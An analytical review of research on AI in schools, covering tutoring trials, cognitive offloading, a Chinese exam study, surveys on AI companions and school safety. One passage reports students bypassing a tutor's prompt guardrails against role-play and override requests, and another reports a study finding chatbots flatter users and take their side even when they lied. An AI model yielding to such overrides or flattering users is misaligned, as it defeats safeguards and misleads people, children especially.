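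Since then, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) has reported a trial with more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. In March 2026 the students spent one class period on NUMI, a math practice program, and took a short test about a week later. Everyone had videos, practice problems and worked solutions. A random half also had an AI tutor, which offered first hints and talked students through their mistakes without simply giving them the answer. The researchers also required a random half of the students, some with the tutor and some without, to get three questions in a row right before moving on.

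The AI tutor alone made almost no difference to scores on the test a week later. The three-in-a-row rule alone also made almost no difference, although it raised the share of students who got three right answers in a row by almost 29 percentage points. Three right answers in a row are evidently a poor sign that a student will remember the material. Among students who had to follow the rule, those with AI did about three percentage points better on a question of the type they had practiced first. Oreopoulos and colleagues think the rule gave students a reason to use the AI properly, since students who only got an answer from it would be stuck on the next question.

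The three-point gain is small and only marginally significant. But it is about as large as the effect of the practice itself, and the other students also had a decent program. The gain came from a single 50-minute class period, which is too short to expect much more. A year of such lessons would not necessarily produce a large gain.

Oreopoulos and colleagues also suggest that students in Turkey may have lost interest in GPT Tutor once they realized it wouldn't give them the answers, which could explain why it produced no gain. The chat logs are evidence against this, because students sent GPT Tutor significantly more messages than GPT Base and spent 13 percent more time with it. It is unclear why the extra effort didn't improve exam results.

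### Tutors with people behind them

Burns is more hopeful in her review of AI tutoring. She describes four randomized trials from Nigeria, the UK and the United States, and reports "substantial learning gains across all studies". She credits the gains to tools that ask guiding questions, break problems into steps and lead students to find their own mistakes.

That summary seems too strong for at least one of them. The UK trial is almost certainly the one that Google and the education company Eedi ran with 165 secondary school students. According to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, it tested LearnLM, a Google tutoring system that drafts replies for a human tutor to review. Students with LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better on later topics than students with human tutors alone. But according to a reader's comment on an Eedi newsletter post, the plausible range runs from 1.5 points worse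 to 12.4 points better, with a 93.6 percent chance that the effect is positive. LearnLM probably helped, but the trial doesn't establish that the benefit was substantial.

Burns also calls her four trials "exemplary cases", which is a good reason not to treat them as typical. She cites the Turkish trial only when discussing concerns about AI tutors, and doesn't mention that a tutor with sensible safeguards failed to raise exam scores.

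In three of her four trials, the AI complemented people rather than replacing them. The Stanford trial went furthest in this direction, because its AI, Tutor CoPilot, never talked to students. It suggested guiding questions and other moves to human tutors during online lessons. Fesler and colleagues report that in the trial, which had 900 tutors, students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic when their tutor had the AI. For students of lower-rated tutors, the gain was 9 points. These are some of the best results in the field.

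Many children ignore AI tutors that work without people, so vetted content and careful safeguards aren't enough to make these tools useful. The National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, another Stanford publication, describes two randomized trials of an AI reading platform for elementary school students. When the children worked on their own, 40 to 47 percent never used it, and those who did averaged only two to five minutes a week. Adding people to check in and encourage them raised use, but reading scores didn't improve.

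### Cases that fit neither label

Suppose a history teacher has her class question ChatGPT about the causes of the First World War and then check its answers against two books. ChatGPT is a wide, general-purpose tool, but this looks like narrow use of it, because the teacher has set the task and students can't finish it by copying. Similarly, in the Nigerian trial, teachers monitored and guided students' use of a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

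The GPT Base classes in Turkey also had teachers in the room, but during practice the teachers' main job was to keep students off other websites. Students in these classes did worse than students with textbooks. How a teacher has students use a chatbot seems to matter more than whether the teacher is present.

In the opposite case, a student gets a tutoring tool to give answers. Hamsa Bastani, who helped lead the Turkish trial, told the Stanford reviewers that "students keep bypassing heuristic guardrails". In GPT Tutor, those guardrails were sentences in a prompt, one of which told the model to ignore requests to role-play or to override its instructions. A persistent student can sometimes get around such rules, and the tool then works like an ordinary chatbot. The rule in Tennessee is harder to bypass because it is part of the program and doesn't depend on the AI following instructions.

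Students can get around any guardrail more easily by opening ChatGPT in another tab. In the Turkish trial, a teacher and an assistant watched for this. At home there is usually nobody to watch, so a tutor that did no harm in a supervised classroom might do harm when a school assigns it for homework. The trial can't show whether it would, which is a serious gap because Winthrop's main worry about learning is homework.

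Studying alone with a chatbot counts as wide use in the report's terms, but a motivated student may well learn from it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn a new topic with or without access to AI. Students with access scored a quarter of a standard deviation higher, and the gain was still there a week later. The gain is slightly larger than the loss from GPT Base. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time looking for information, which partly explains the gain.

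Undergraduates learning something new are quite different from 15-year-olds with a page of graded problems, but the difference may be less about age than about what students want from the chatbot. Oreopoulos and colleagues mention a study of coding classes in which students who asked for explanations tended to learn more, while those who asked for solutions didn't. This is only a correlation, and keen students may both ask for explanations and learn more anyway, but it fits the Turkish evidence of copying.

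A student's purpose is the hardest of the four features for a school to control, and software can't reliably detect it. But a school can influence it, for instance by no longer grading practice work, so that copying an answer doesn't improve a student's grade.

### How far the evidence supports the distinction

One strong trial supports the claim that wide use harms learning, but only when a chatbot will do a teenager's graded math practice on request. The undergraduates are a clear counterexample to any broader version of the claim. None of these experiments was a study of children who talked to an AI companion every evening or had a chatbot do their homework for a year, which is much of what the report means by wide use.

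The evidence that narrow use helps is weaker than Burns and colleagues suggest. Safeguards prevented harm in Turkey, which is valuable if students will use AI anyway. But the gains over good ordinary materials are so far small or uncertain, and the more convincing ones involve a human tutor. It would be more accurate to say that narrow use is safer and that some designs are promising.

Practice scores are a poor guide to which designs improve learning, since GPT Tutor more than doubled them without raising exam scores. A district that wants to buy an AI tutor should ask how its users score on a test taken without AI at least a week later, compared with students who used the same program with the AI switched off.

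## What relying on AI may do to children's thinking

The harm that most worries the Brookings team would take months or years of homework to appear, so a week-long test of whether students remember a math lesson would miss it. The report, as quoted by Winthrop in a Brookings commentary of May 2026, describes students who "offload" tasks to AI, see that they get good grades for less time and effort, and so come to depend on it more. Burns and colleagues call this a "positive feedback loop" and expect it to end in "cognitive decline".

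The Brookings report presents the loop as something the study's participants believed, and its team didn't measure it. Fortune (2026) left out that qualification and wrote of "a measurable decline in critical thinking skills".

### One essay a month

Suppose a ninth-grade English teacher assigns an essay every month on a question about a play or novel. In September the question is whether Brutus was right to join the plot against Julius Caesar. One student writes the whole essay herself and then has ChatGPT correct it. She gets an A−, so in October she has ChatGPT do a bit more of the work.

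| Month | What she hands to ChatGPT | Time saved | What she practices less |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Correcting the draft | 20 minutes | Noticing where her own sentences go wrong |
| October | Turning her outline into paragraphs | 2 hours | Putting a thought into words and finding out whether it holds up |
| November | The outline as well | 3 hours | Ordering an argument and choosing what to leave out |
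| December | Finding the quotations | 4 hours | Weighing evidence, including evidence against her view |
| January | Reading the book and choosing a thesis | The whole weekend | Reading closely and making up her mind |

By January, the student in the table only has to submit the essay. Some students start at that last stage. *When AI Does the Homework, Students Lose the Skills That Matter Most* (Schwartz, 2026), a commentary for the research organization RAND, mentions a project whose observers visited 32 classrooms in seven US states. The project's lead researcher watched students google a question and paste in Google's AI-written answer, usually without reading it.

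Burns and colleagues describe the time saved and the grades as rewards for using AI. Lost practice could also make this student rely on it more. In January, an outline would take her longer to write than it did in September and would turn out worse. ChatGPT would be as quick as ever, so going back to doing the work herself would get harder each month. A closed-book exam would interrupt this cycle because her grade would depend on what she can do alone, but an exam in June would come too late to warn her in October.

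According to Fortune, the report calls the result of relying on AI "passenger mode", in which students attend school but do the bare minimum. Winthrop warns, according to GBH, that children who get answers from AI don't learn to tell truth from fiction or understand what makes a good argument.

### Offloading, decline and stunting

Cognitive offloading can lead to cognitive decline or to what Winthrop calls cognitive stunting. Decline is the loss of an ability, while stunting is the failure of an ability to develop because a child practiced it too little. A driver who follows GPS, for example, is offloading navigation. If after ten years she can no longer find her way across her own city, her ability to navigate has declined. Her son, who has never gone anywhere without GPS, may never learn to read a map, which would be stunting.

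Winthrop began arguing for the term "stunting" at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, and in May she explained why the report's own terms, "offloading" and "decline", didn't satisfy her. People have always offloaded, she argued, usually to their advantage. She buys her food in a grocery store, for example, though her ancestors were surely better at foraging. "Decline" usually refers to old age, whereas children are still building their abilities.

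Her main reason is that a child who hands over a task before learning to do it skips the practice that would have taught the skill. This follows the report's contrast between students and professionals who have already mastered their work. In a passage that fitzyhistory quotes, Burns and colleagues add that children's brains are still pruning and strengthening connections, which takes repeated effort, and that children are worse than adults at monitoring their own thinking.

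Mastery of a skill probably matters more than age. An adult who starts learning Spanish and has an app translate everything is in the same position as a child. A 17-year-old who has already written forty good lab reports may lose very little by getting help with the next one.

The choice of word also affects what researchers should look for. They can detect decline by comparing a person with her younger self, but a stunted child still improves, so detecting stunting requires a comparison with other children or with a norm. Suppose children normally gain 10 points a year on a reasoning test, and heavy AI users gain seven. After three years the heavy users have gained 21 points and their parents see steady progress, but they are nine points behind where they would have been.

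### The comparison with physical growth

Winthrop suggests that AI may leave children with too little effortful thinking, which she compares to poor nutrition, a major cause of physical stunting. US pediatricians have checked children's height and weight against norms for their age since 1977.

The analogy is useful at least as a guide to interpreting low scores. A child's low growth rate is a reason to investigate rather than a diagnosis, since chronic infection or lack of care can also stunt growth. A low reasoning score would need investigating too, because poor sleep or social media might be responsible.

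The comparison to stunted growth is weaker as a description of the harm. Height is a single quantity that a ruler measures reliably, while critical thinking is a set of skills that depend on knowledge, so a child may reason well about football and badly about chemistry. Nobody knows how much effortful thinking a child needs. The word "stunting" also suggests lifelong consequences, which physical stunting can have, but none of the studies below shows that a student who had ChatGPT write her essays at 14 couldn't learn to write them at 19.

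Downes (2026), in *Cognitive Stunting*, doubts that a growth chart for thinking could work, because the kind of growth people want changes with each new technology. Calculators changed the arithmetic that schools expected of a ten-year-old, but not her healthy height. This is a serious problem for a single chart of "thinking", but less serious for skills that children will need whatever the technology, such as noticing when evidence doesn't support a claim. People also need that skill to check a chatbot's answers.

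### A survey of AI use and critical thinking

Winthrop's early evidence includes a "large study" that linked AI use with lower critical-thinking scores, especially among young people. She almost certainly means *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025), which is based on a survey of 666 people in the UK recruited through social media. The youngest group was aged 17 to 25, and 48 percent of the sample had doctorates, so the survey is a poor guide to schoolchildren.

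The questionnaire had 23 questions to cover each person's background, AI use, offloading and critical thinking. Gerlich took some of the critical-thinking questions from an established test, but the full test has 50 items. In other questions, participants rated themselves.

People who used AI more scored lower. The strength of the link is unclear because one table gives the correlation as −0.49 and another as −0.68. The weaker correlation is more believable. A correlation of −0.68 would mean that AI use alone accounts for 46 percent of the variation in scores, but Gerlich's regression, which combines AI use with education and other factors, accounts for only 24 percent. If both calculations used the same scores, that is impossible, because adding factors to a regression can't lower the share of variation it accounts for. The tables also disagree on the correlation between AI use and offloading.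 One gives +0.72, which the Brookings report cites, and the other gives +0.89.

Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a different table, which had duplicated the one before it, and he said his conclusions were unaffected. The corrected article still contains both sets of correlations.

Even a precise correlation wouldn't show that using AI caused the lower scores. Gerlich surveyed each person once, so people who already disliked hard thinking may have used AI more. The youngest participants used AI most and scored lowest, but better-educated people scored higher, and young people have had less time to complete advanced degrees. Their lower scores may therefore partly reflect less education. A single survey also can't show whether an effect lasts.

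### Brain activity during essay writing

An experiment can give stronger evidence of cause because the researchers decide who uses AI. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab reported one in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), with adults from universities in the Boston area. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026), a detailed critique, describes the design. Fifty-four people wrote essays in three sessions, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tool. The researchers recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). In a fourth session, 18 participants switched, so that ChatGPT users wrote unaided and people who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The sessions took place over four months.

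Kosmyna and colleagues found that the ChatGPT group had the weakest "connectivity", meaning statistical links between the signals at different electrodes. This group also felt the least ownership of their essays and remembered them worst. According to Education Futures, 83 percent of the ChatGPT group couldn't quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with about 11 percent in the other groups. Each group had 18 people, so that is 15 people compared with two in each of the other groups.

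A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so ChatGPT probably caused it. But the gap doesn't show that ChatGPT damaged students' memory, since a student who copies a friend's essay can't quote it either. The finding matters for schools because the students who used ChatGPT learned little from their essays.

The brain recordings are harder to interpret. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study like this would need about 159 participants. They also point out that the team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data and didn't explain clearly how it had corrected for chance findings. In one frequency band, ChatGPT users even seemed to have more connections than people writing unaided. Weaker connectivity could reflect lower motivation or shifts in attention.

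Kosmyna and colleagues use the term "cognitive debt" for what people build up when they hand over mental work. However, people who used a search engine could quote their essays just as well as people who used no tool, so handing over part of the work doesn't always create this debt.

The evidence that the effects lasted comes from the fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users still showed weaker brain connectivity when they wrote without it. Only 18 people took part in that session, and they wrote on topics they had already covered. Stanković and colleagues also found that the paper contradicts itself about which of the two groups quoted more accurately.

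According to Education Futures, teachers found the AI-influenced essays more fluent and better structured, though with less original insight. Winthrop's description of the ChatGPT essays as "of lower quality" is therefore too simple.

### Thirty months of exam results in China

Much better evidence about school-age children appeared in June 2026. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China, with up to 30 months of data on each. Students reported when they first used generative AI. Almost none had used it in 2022, but about 80 percent had by June 2025.

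For each group of new users, the researchers compared the change in scores since the month before they started using AI with the change among students who never started. This method, called difference-in-differences, works even if AI users are better or worse students to begin with, but it assumes that the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel without AI. Before students started using AI, the two groups' averages were almost identical from month to month.

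The table gives the estimated effects. Score changes are percentages of the average score among students not yet using AI.

| Outcome | Effect of starting to use AI | Time since starting |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% | About 6 months |
| Time per homework assignment | From 64 to 45 minutes | About 6 months |
| Monthly closed-book exams | −20% | About 6 months |
| High school entrance exam | −24% | 2 years or more |
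| College entrance exam | −18% | 2 years or more |

This closely resembles the loop in the Brookings report. Homework gets quicker and earns better grades, while students learn less. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent finished their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than almost anyone without AI. The exam losses were concentrated in this group. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students did about as well on exams. Exam losses were 5 percent among students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week and 30 percent among those who reported five hours or more.

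Younger students also lost more, 24 percent in lower secondary school compared with 17 percent in upper secondary. That fits Winthrop's argument about timing, but teachers told the researchers that older students did more of their work under supervision and faced tighter limits on AI.

The evidence that AI use caused the falls is strong, though not as strong as in a randomized trial, because something else could have changed in the month a student started using AI. A first smartphone, for example, gives a student access to games as well as chatbots. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students who weren't using AI had a fall of more than 20 percent within six months. Most students still weren't using AI in 2022 and 2023, so if phones or illness often caused such falls, many more non-users should have had one. The entrance-exam estimates are less certain, because students take these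 exams only once or twice and the researchers couldn't check for parallel trends beforehand.

The size of the losses is harder to believe. In math the loss was 0.84 standard deviations, four times as large as in the Turkish trial of GPT Base, although the percentage losses were similar (22 and 17 percent). Students also saved only 5 or 6 percent of their weekly study time, yet their exam scores fell by a fifth. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is an unusually effective way to study, and that students who hand over weekend homework to AI probably hand over other schoolwork too. Both explanations are plausible, but it would be good to replicate the result in a second county before relying on the exact figures.

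The losses lasted as long as the researchers could track them, which was more than two years for the earliest users. But the study compares students who have started using AI with students who haven't, so it can't show whether users would catch up if they stopped. If they did, "stunted" would be the wrong word, because they would have been behind only for a while.

Exams also test knowledge as well as thinking. The losses were largest in the social sciences, at 27 percent, and smallest in Chinese, at 9 percent. That pattern looks more like gaps in what students learned than a general loss of reasoning ability, though the entrance exams do require students to combine topics from several years.

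Another 2026 analysis, of 3.2 million interactions with adaptive tutoring software over ten years, had similar findings, according to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use. After ChatGPT's release, study time fell sharply on problems that AI could easily do, and there was a lasting drop in scores on later supervised tests of what people remembered.

### Calculators, weaker students and poor assignments

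Education Futures traces the fear of offloading back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will weaken memory. Schools adapted to calculators by spending less time on hand computation and more on concepts. Offloading can also help people learn, because students who save their notes free up attention and often learn the next topic better.

According to GBH, Burns and colleagues accept that calculators and keyboards took over some mental and manual work but think AI has "turbocharged" the process. A student using a calculator to divide 391 by 17 still has to work out that the problem calls for division, whereas ChatGPT takes the problem as the teacher wrote it and returns a finished answer. Teachers could move from arithmetic to concepts because calculators handled only the arithmetic, but ChatGPT can handle the concepts too.

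The history of calculators gives some reason to expect schools and students to adapt again. In the Chinese county, the loss after five months of AI use shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to a still large 16 percent in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues think students or teachers were learning to cope.

Another objection is that weaker students may use AI more, so that low scores lead to AI use rather than result from it. This is a good reason to distrust Gerlich's survey as evidence of harm, but it doesn't explain the Chinese results. In China, students in the top third were slightly more likely to start using AI than those in the bottom third, and they lost more, 24 percent against 16. AI users who rushed their homework had also started with much the same exam scores as those who didn't.

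fitzyhistory puts the blame on assignments, arguing that schools keep setting tasks that students would rather hand over and give them no compelling reason not to. Similarly, Education Futures argues that if an algorithm can easily write a five-paragraph essay, schools should ask what they want to assess. But nobody needs another essay about Brutus. The teacher sets it so that students practice reading and arguing, and they need that practice however well ChatGPT can write.

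The critics are right about incentives, though. Among Chinese students who used AI and had above-average homework scores, those with higher homework scores did worse on exams, so a school that rewards good homework may be rewarding the students who learn least. Better assignments might well prevent this, which would be a reason to change them, but that doesn't contradict the claim that students lose something when they skip the work.

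### What a measure of stunting would need

Winthrop suggests that Congress hold hearings or request studies on whether the United States could track cognitive stunting. The writer Tim Green, whom Downes quotes, argues that without a way to measure it, nobody will know what AI did "until the children are grown".

Winthrop leaves most of the design open but names some places to start. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) Toolbox includes cognitive tests with norms for each age from 7 to over 85, and companion tests cover ages 3 to 6. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study follows more than 10,000 young people and aims to set standards for normal brain development. Norms for some mental abilities therefore already exist, and Winthrop asks whether they would show the effects of less practice at thinking.

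Toolbox scores might not show a decline in students' reasoning, because the Toolbox tests abilities such as attention, working memory and vocabulary. A student who stopped writing her own essays could sort cards by color and shape as fast as ever and still be unable to defend a thesis. A usable measure would need tasks closer to essay writing. For example, students could read two conflicting accounts of an event, decide which has better support and explain why in writing, under supervision and without AI.

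Setting the norm is harder because if it is based on children tested in 2027, when most of them use AI, a child who reasons worse than her older sister did at the same age may look average. Researchers would need results from before ChatGPT, or from children who use very little AI. The ABCD Study has such results because it enrolled its participants at age nine or ten between 2016 and 2018. But those participants are now about 17 to 20, and there is no such baseline for today's seven-year-olds.

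Researchers would also have to test the same children repeatedly, because stunting means slow growth and a single low score can't show that. They would need to know how each child uses AI, preferably from chat logs, because a child who asks for explanations and one who asks for answers might both report an hour a day. Winthrop adds that social media, lack of exercise and lack of sleep could contribute to stunting, so they would have to record those too.

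Such a test would suit groups better than individual children. A child's score on a half-hour reasoning test depends on the topic and on how the child feels that morning, so one low score could frighten parents for no reason. Averaging several hundred scores each year could show a school district whether its heavy AI users are falling behind classmates who started at the same level.

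## Risks to relationships, safety, independence and equality

Besides the risk to thinking, Burns and colleagues list risks to social and emotional development, trust and safety, along with dependence and inequality. Reasoning tests don't measure social skills such as making up with a friend after a quarrel. Much of the evidence on these other risks comes from surveys, and some of the best-known figures are easy to misread.

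### A chatbot that takes the child's side

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. NPR quotes Winthrop's example of a child who complains about being asked to wash the dishes and says she hates her parents. The chatbot will probably reply that she is right and that it understands her. A friend would tell her that he washes the dishes at home all the time and doesn't see what she is complaining about.

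The friend's answer is less soothing but more useful, because the child learns what other families expect and gets practice at hearing that she is wrong. Winthrop thinks that children who build their social skills largely with chatbots will be very uncomfortable when people disagree with them. That would affect school too because, as Winthrop told Vilcarino, taking feedback is central to teaching and learning. A student who is used to constant praise may take corrections as an insult.

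AI companions could make this worse. In its commentary on the report, Brookings argues that a chatbot's conversational tone and imitated empathy lead many young people to confuse a program with a person, and that companions exploit emotional vulnerability by offering unconditional regard. Friendship takes skills that companions never require, because human friends get bored, take offense and have problems of their own.

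Winthrop made up the conversation about the dishes, but there is good evidence that chatbots behave this way. *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That's Bad for Students* (Sparks, 2026) describes a study by a Stanford team, published in *Science*. The researchers compared the judgments of 11 popular AI models with those of a Reddit community whose members vote on whether someone did the right thing in a conflict. On average, the chatbots sided with the advice-seeker about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the advice-seeker had lied or broken the law.

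The team then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In one, participants evaluated AI advice, and in the other they talked to a chatbot about a conflict. The researchers randomly chose who got sycophantic advice. Those who did became significantly more certain that they were right and somewhat less willing to apologize or compromise. They also judged the sycophantic chatbots more helpful and trustworthy, so users can't be relied on to avoid them.

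Random assignment makes this strong evidence that flattery changes how people handle a quarrel. But the participants were adults, and a change of mind after one conversation doesn't show that flattery makes people unable to take criticism in the long term. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, thinks the implications could be "even more critical" for children. That is plausible, since a ten-year-old has less experience with which to judge what a chatbot tells her, but she probably also has parents, teachers and classmates who disagree with her every day. The danger is greatest for a child who has few such people, and no study has yet followed such children for several years.

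### How many students have an AI companion?

*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports the most widely quoted figures, from a survey of 1,030 US high school students by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil rights nonprofit. Forty-two percent of the students said that they or a friend had used AI as a friend or companion in the past school year, and 19 percent said that they or a friend had used it for a romantic relationship.

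NPR and CDT's press release on the survey give the wording as "they or someone they know", but the table in the full report has "they or a friend of theirs". A student may have four close friends and know several hundred people, so the first wording could include far more people.

With either wording, the answers can't give a prevalence rate, the share of students who do something themselves. Suppose one student in a class of 30 has an AI boyfriend and five classmates know about him. Six students, or 20 percent of the class, can truthfully answer yes, although only 3 percent have such a relationship. The figure would be even higher if rumors spread, and lower if students kept these relationships secret.

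Other surveys asked young people only about themselves. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 12 percent of US teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16 percent for casual conversation. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 about mental health advice. According to The Washington Times (2026), 19.2 percent of them had turned to a chatbot when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1 percent a year earlier. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports that 21 percent of 39,761 Ontario students had asked a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships.

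| Who answered | Whose use the question covered | Purpose | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US students in grades 9–12 | Their own or a friend's | Mental health support | 42% |
| US teenagers aged 13–17 | Their own | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| US youth aged 12–21 | Their own | Mental health advice | 19% |
| Ontario students in grades 4–12 | Their own | Help with feelings or relationships | 21% |

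The first two rows may describe much the same behavior, although they look contradictory. If 12 percent of students use AI for support and each student answers for herself and three friends, the chance that at least one of the four does so is 1 − 0.88⁴, or 40 percent. This check is rough because friends tend to resemble one another and may not know what the others do. By the same arithmetic, CDT's 19 percent for romance would correspond to about 5 percent of students, or one in a class of 20, which is still enough to concern a school.

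### Does emotional use cause distress?

In the Ontario study, 57.7 percent of the students who sought emotional support from AI met the criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2 percent of the others. After the researchers accounted for demographics, loneliness, students' sense that they matter to others and their use of AI for schoolwork, the rate was still 26 percent higher among those who sought support.

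Even the smaller number doesn't show what AI does to children, because the team surveyed each student only once and a child who is already miserable has more reason to ask a chatbot for comfort. Kamilla Bonnesen, who led the analysis, says the result "doesn't mean that AI is causing these struggles". The adjustment could also hide some harm. If talking to a chatbot makes children lonelier, comparing equally lonely children removes part of that effect.

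*Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health* (Langreo, 2026) and *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026), both news reports from the fall of 2026, also report links between how young people use AI and their mental health. Chatterjee cites survey data from the nonprofit Common Sense Media in which nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. More surveys of this kind will not show whether chatbot use causes distress or distress leads to chatbot use. Researchers would have to follow the same children to see which comes first, or ask a randomly chosen group of them to stop using chatbots for a month.

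Bonnesen and her colleagues suggest treating emotional use as a sign that a child may need more human support. The sign is useful, but schools shouldn't rely on it alone, because the Ontario percentages imply that only about a third of the students with serious emotional problems had turned to AI for support. A counselor who looked only for chatbot use would miss the other two-thirds.

### Who did the work, and who graded it?

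Teachers and students suspect each other of leaving the writing and grading of essays to AI. In CDT's survey, 71 percent of the 806 teachers agreed that student use of AI had given them the extra burden of working out whether students' work was their own. Among students, 49 percent agreed that teachers who use AI in class aren't really doing their job, as did 50 percent of parents, though 85 percent of the teachers had used AI.

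Students are in a weaker position than teachers. A teacher who doubts that a student wrote an essay can have him write in class, but the student can hardly ask the teacher to prove that she read it.

Burns and colleagues also worry that students will come to trust AI over people. In CDT's survey, 38 percent of students said that when they don't understand something, they would rather work with AI than with a teacher. Some of them may be shy, or have a teacher with 30 other students to help. But teachers learn what confuses a class from the questions students ask, and they don't hear the questions students take to a chatbot.

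Half of the students also agreed that using AI in class makes them feel less connected to their teacher. This is CDT's most relevant finding for the Brookings argument, which depends on children's relationships with adults. The share was 56 percent among students who reported many uses of AI in their classes and 46 percent among those who reported one use or none, which suggests that experience may play some part. But students with almost no AI in their classes have little experience of it there, so much of the 50 percent probably reflects what students think of AI in general.

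More than half of teachers, however, agreed that AI gives teachers more time to interact directly with students. Both groups could be answering honestly, since a teacher may spend the ten minutes that AI saved her at one student's desk while the rest of the class works with a screen. Researchers could test whether relationships are getting worse by asking students in classes with and without AI how well they know their teachers, without mentioning AI.

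### Leaks, deepfakes and school laptops

AI tools can put a child's safety at risk even if they don't change how she thinks or feels. A tutoring program needs to record what a student gets wrong. An AI companion may also collect what she thinks of her parents and whether she has hurt herself. If the company sells those records or a hacker steals them, she can't take them back or change them as she would a password. Burns and colleagues call this an "eternal digital footprint".

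The report also counts sexualized content, harassment, surveillance and bias as safety risks. It illustrates bias with two requests for feedback on a seventh-grader's essay. In one, the student listens to rap music, and in the other, to classical. If a chatbot's comments on the same essay differ systematically between the two requests, they depend on something other than the writing.

Laird and colleagues found that 23 percent of teachers reported a large-scale data breach at their school in the 2024–25 school year. The figure was 18 percent among teachers who used AI for few or no school purposes and 28 percent among those who used it for many. Thirty-six percent of students had heard of a deepfake (a realistic fake picture, video or recording) of someone connected with their school, and 12 percent had heard of a sexual one. Among students who reported many uses of AI in their classes, 61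 percent had heard of a deepfake, compared with 16 percent of those who reported few or none.

*Hand in Hand* says in its subtitle that schools' embrace of AI is "connected to" increased risks. It is hard to see how schools' use of AI could cause deepfakes, since a student can make a fake nude picture of a classmate without the tools teachers use to plan lessons. Students who pay attention to AI probably notice both more AI in their classes and more talk about deepfakes, which could explain the connection. The share of students who had heard of a deepfake also fell from 40 to 36 percent in a year when schools used AI in more ways. The survey didn't establish whether any of the breaches involved an AI system.

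The phrase "heard of" has the same problem as "a friend of theirs", because a whole school can hear about one picture. Only 21 percent of teachers said their school or district had shared a policy on sexual deepfakes. This is a better reason for concern than the correlation, because a school needs to know what to do about even one such picture.

Schools are also more involved in private chatbot use than they may realize, and those that hand out laptops can't treat it as purely a family matter. Of students who talk to AI for personal reasons, 31 percent say they do so on a device, tool or software that their school provides. Education Week has reported on a lawsuit that blames a school-issued Chromebook for a 13-year-old student's mental health crisis. The lawsuit alleges that she used the laptop and Google's Gemini chatbot to get feedback about her mental health, and that the responses were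 problematic.

Monitoring the laptops carries its own risks, and Brookings lists surveillance among them. Software that could alert a counselor to a desperate message would also have to read the harmless ones. Eighty-nine percent of teachers say their school already tracks what students do online, and of those, 29 percent say the tracking extends to students' personal devices.

### Reliance and addiction

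"We are completely addicted," one teacher told the Brookings researchers, who argue that dependence on AI can erode students' autonomy and agency. This is separate from their claim about thinking skills, since a student could write good essays without ChatGPT and still feel unable to make a decision without asking it. AI companions add an emotional pull because they are always available and can keep talking indefinitely. Brookings refers to "digital attachment disorder", which isn't an established psychiatric diagnosis.

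For schoolwork, "addicted" seems too strong. ChatGPT use drops during the summer, which would be unusual if students were addicted. *How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026) also reports a Common Sense Media survey of 1,017 teenagers, who said that when they get stuck on schoolwork, they prefer to solve the problem themselves or ask a teacher, parent or friend before turning to AI. They may have given the answer they thought they ought to give. Still, the two findings suggest that most students use AI to finish assignments quickly and would do without it if they had to.

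There is more reason to worry about a small group. YouthREX's *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* describes a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 by the research company Surgo Health. The company labeled 9 percent of young AI users "emotionally entangled superusers" and found that they were becoming the most dependent on AI. They had the greatest emotional needs, and some had experienced bullying, violence at home or parents who put them down.

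Many young people who used chatbots as therapy were also unhappy with the outcome. Continuing to use something that doesn't help is closer to dependence than heavy use is. But the survey can't show that the chatbot created the need, and taking it away from a teenager with a violent father would not stop the violence. She needs an adult she can trust. Until she has one, the chatbot may be better than nothing or may keep her from looking for one, and nobody knows which is more common.

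### Do poorer schools get less accurate AI?

Winthrop argues that richer schools can afford more advanced and more accurate models. Burns and colleagues call this gap the "AI accuracy divide". Winthrop told NPR that schools have never before had to pay extra for accuracy in educational technology.

The historical claim is doubtful. Schools have long paid for encyclopedia subscriptions and new textbooks, while poorer schools made do with old ones. More advanced models generally make fewer mistakes, but neither NPR nor Piedmont Exedra, which also reports the claim, gives a figure for the difference in accuracy between free and paid tools on schoolwork.

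The gap between free and paid chatbots also changes quickly. In 2023, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 required a subscription. In May 2024, OpenAI began giving free users limited access to a newer model, GPT-4o. Paying customers still usually get the best model first, but the free chatbots of 2026 answer ordinary school questions far better than the paid version of ChatGPT did in 2023.

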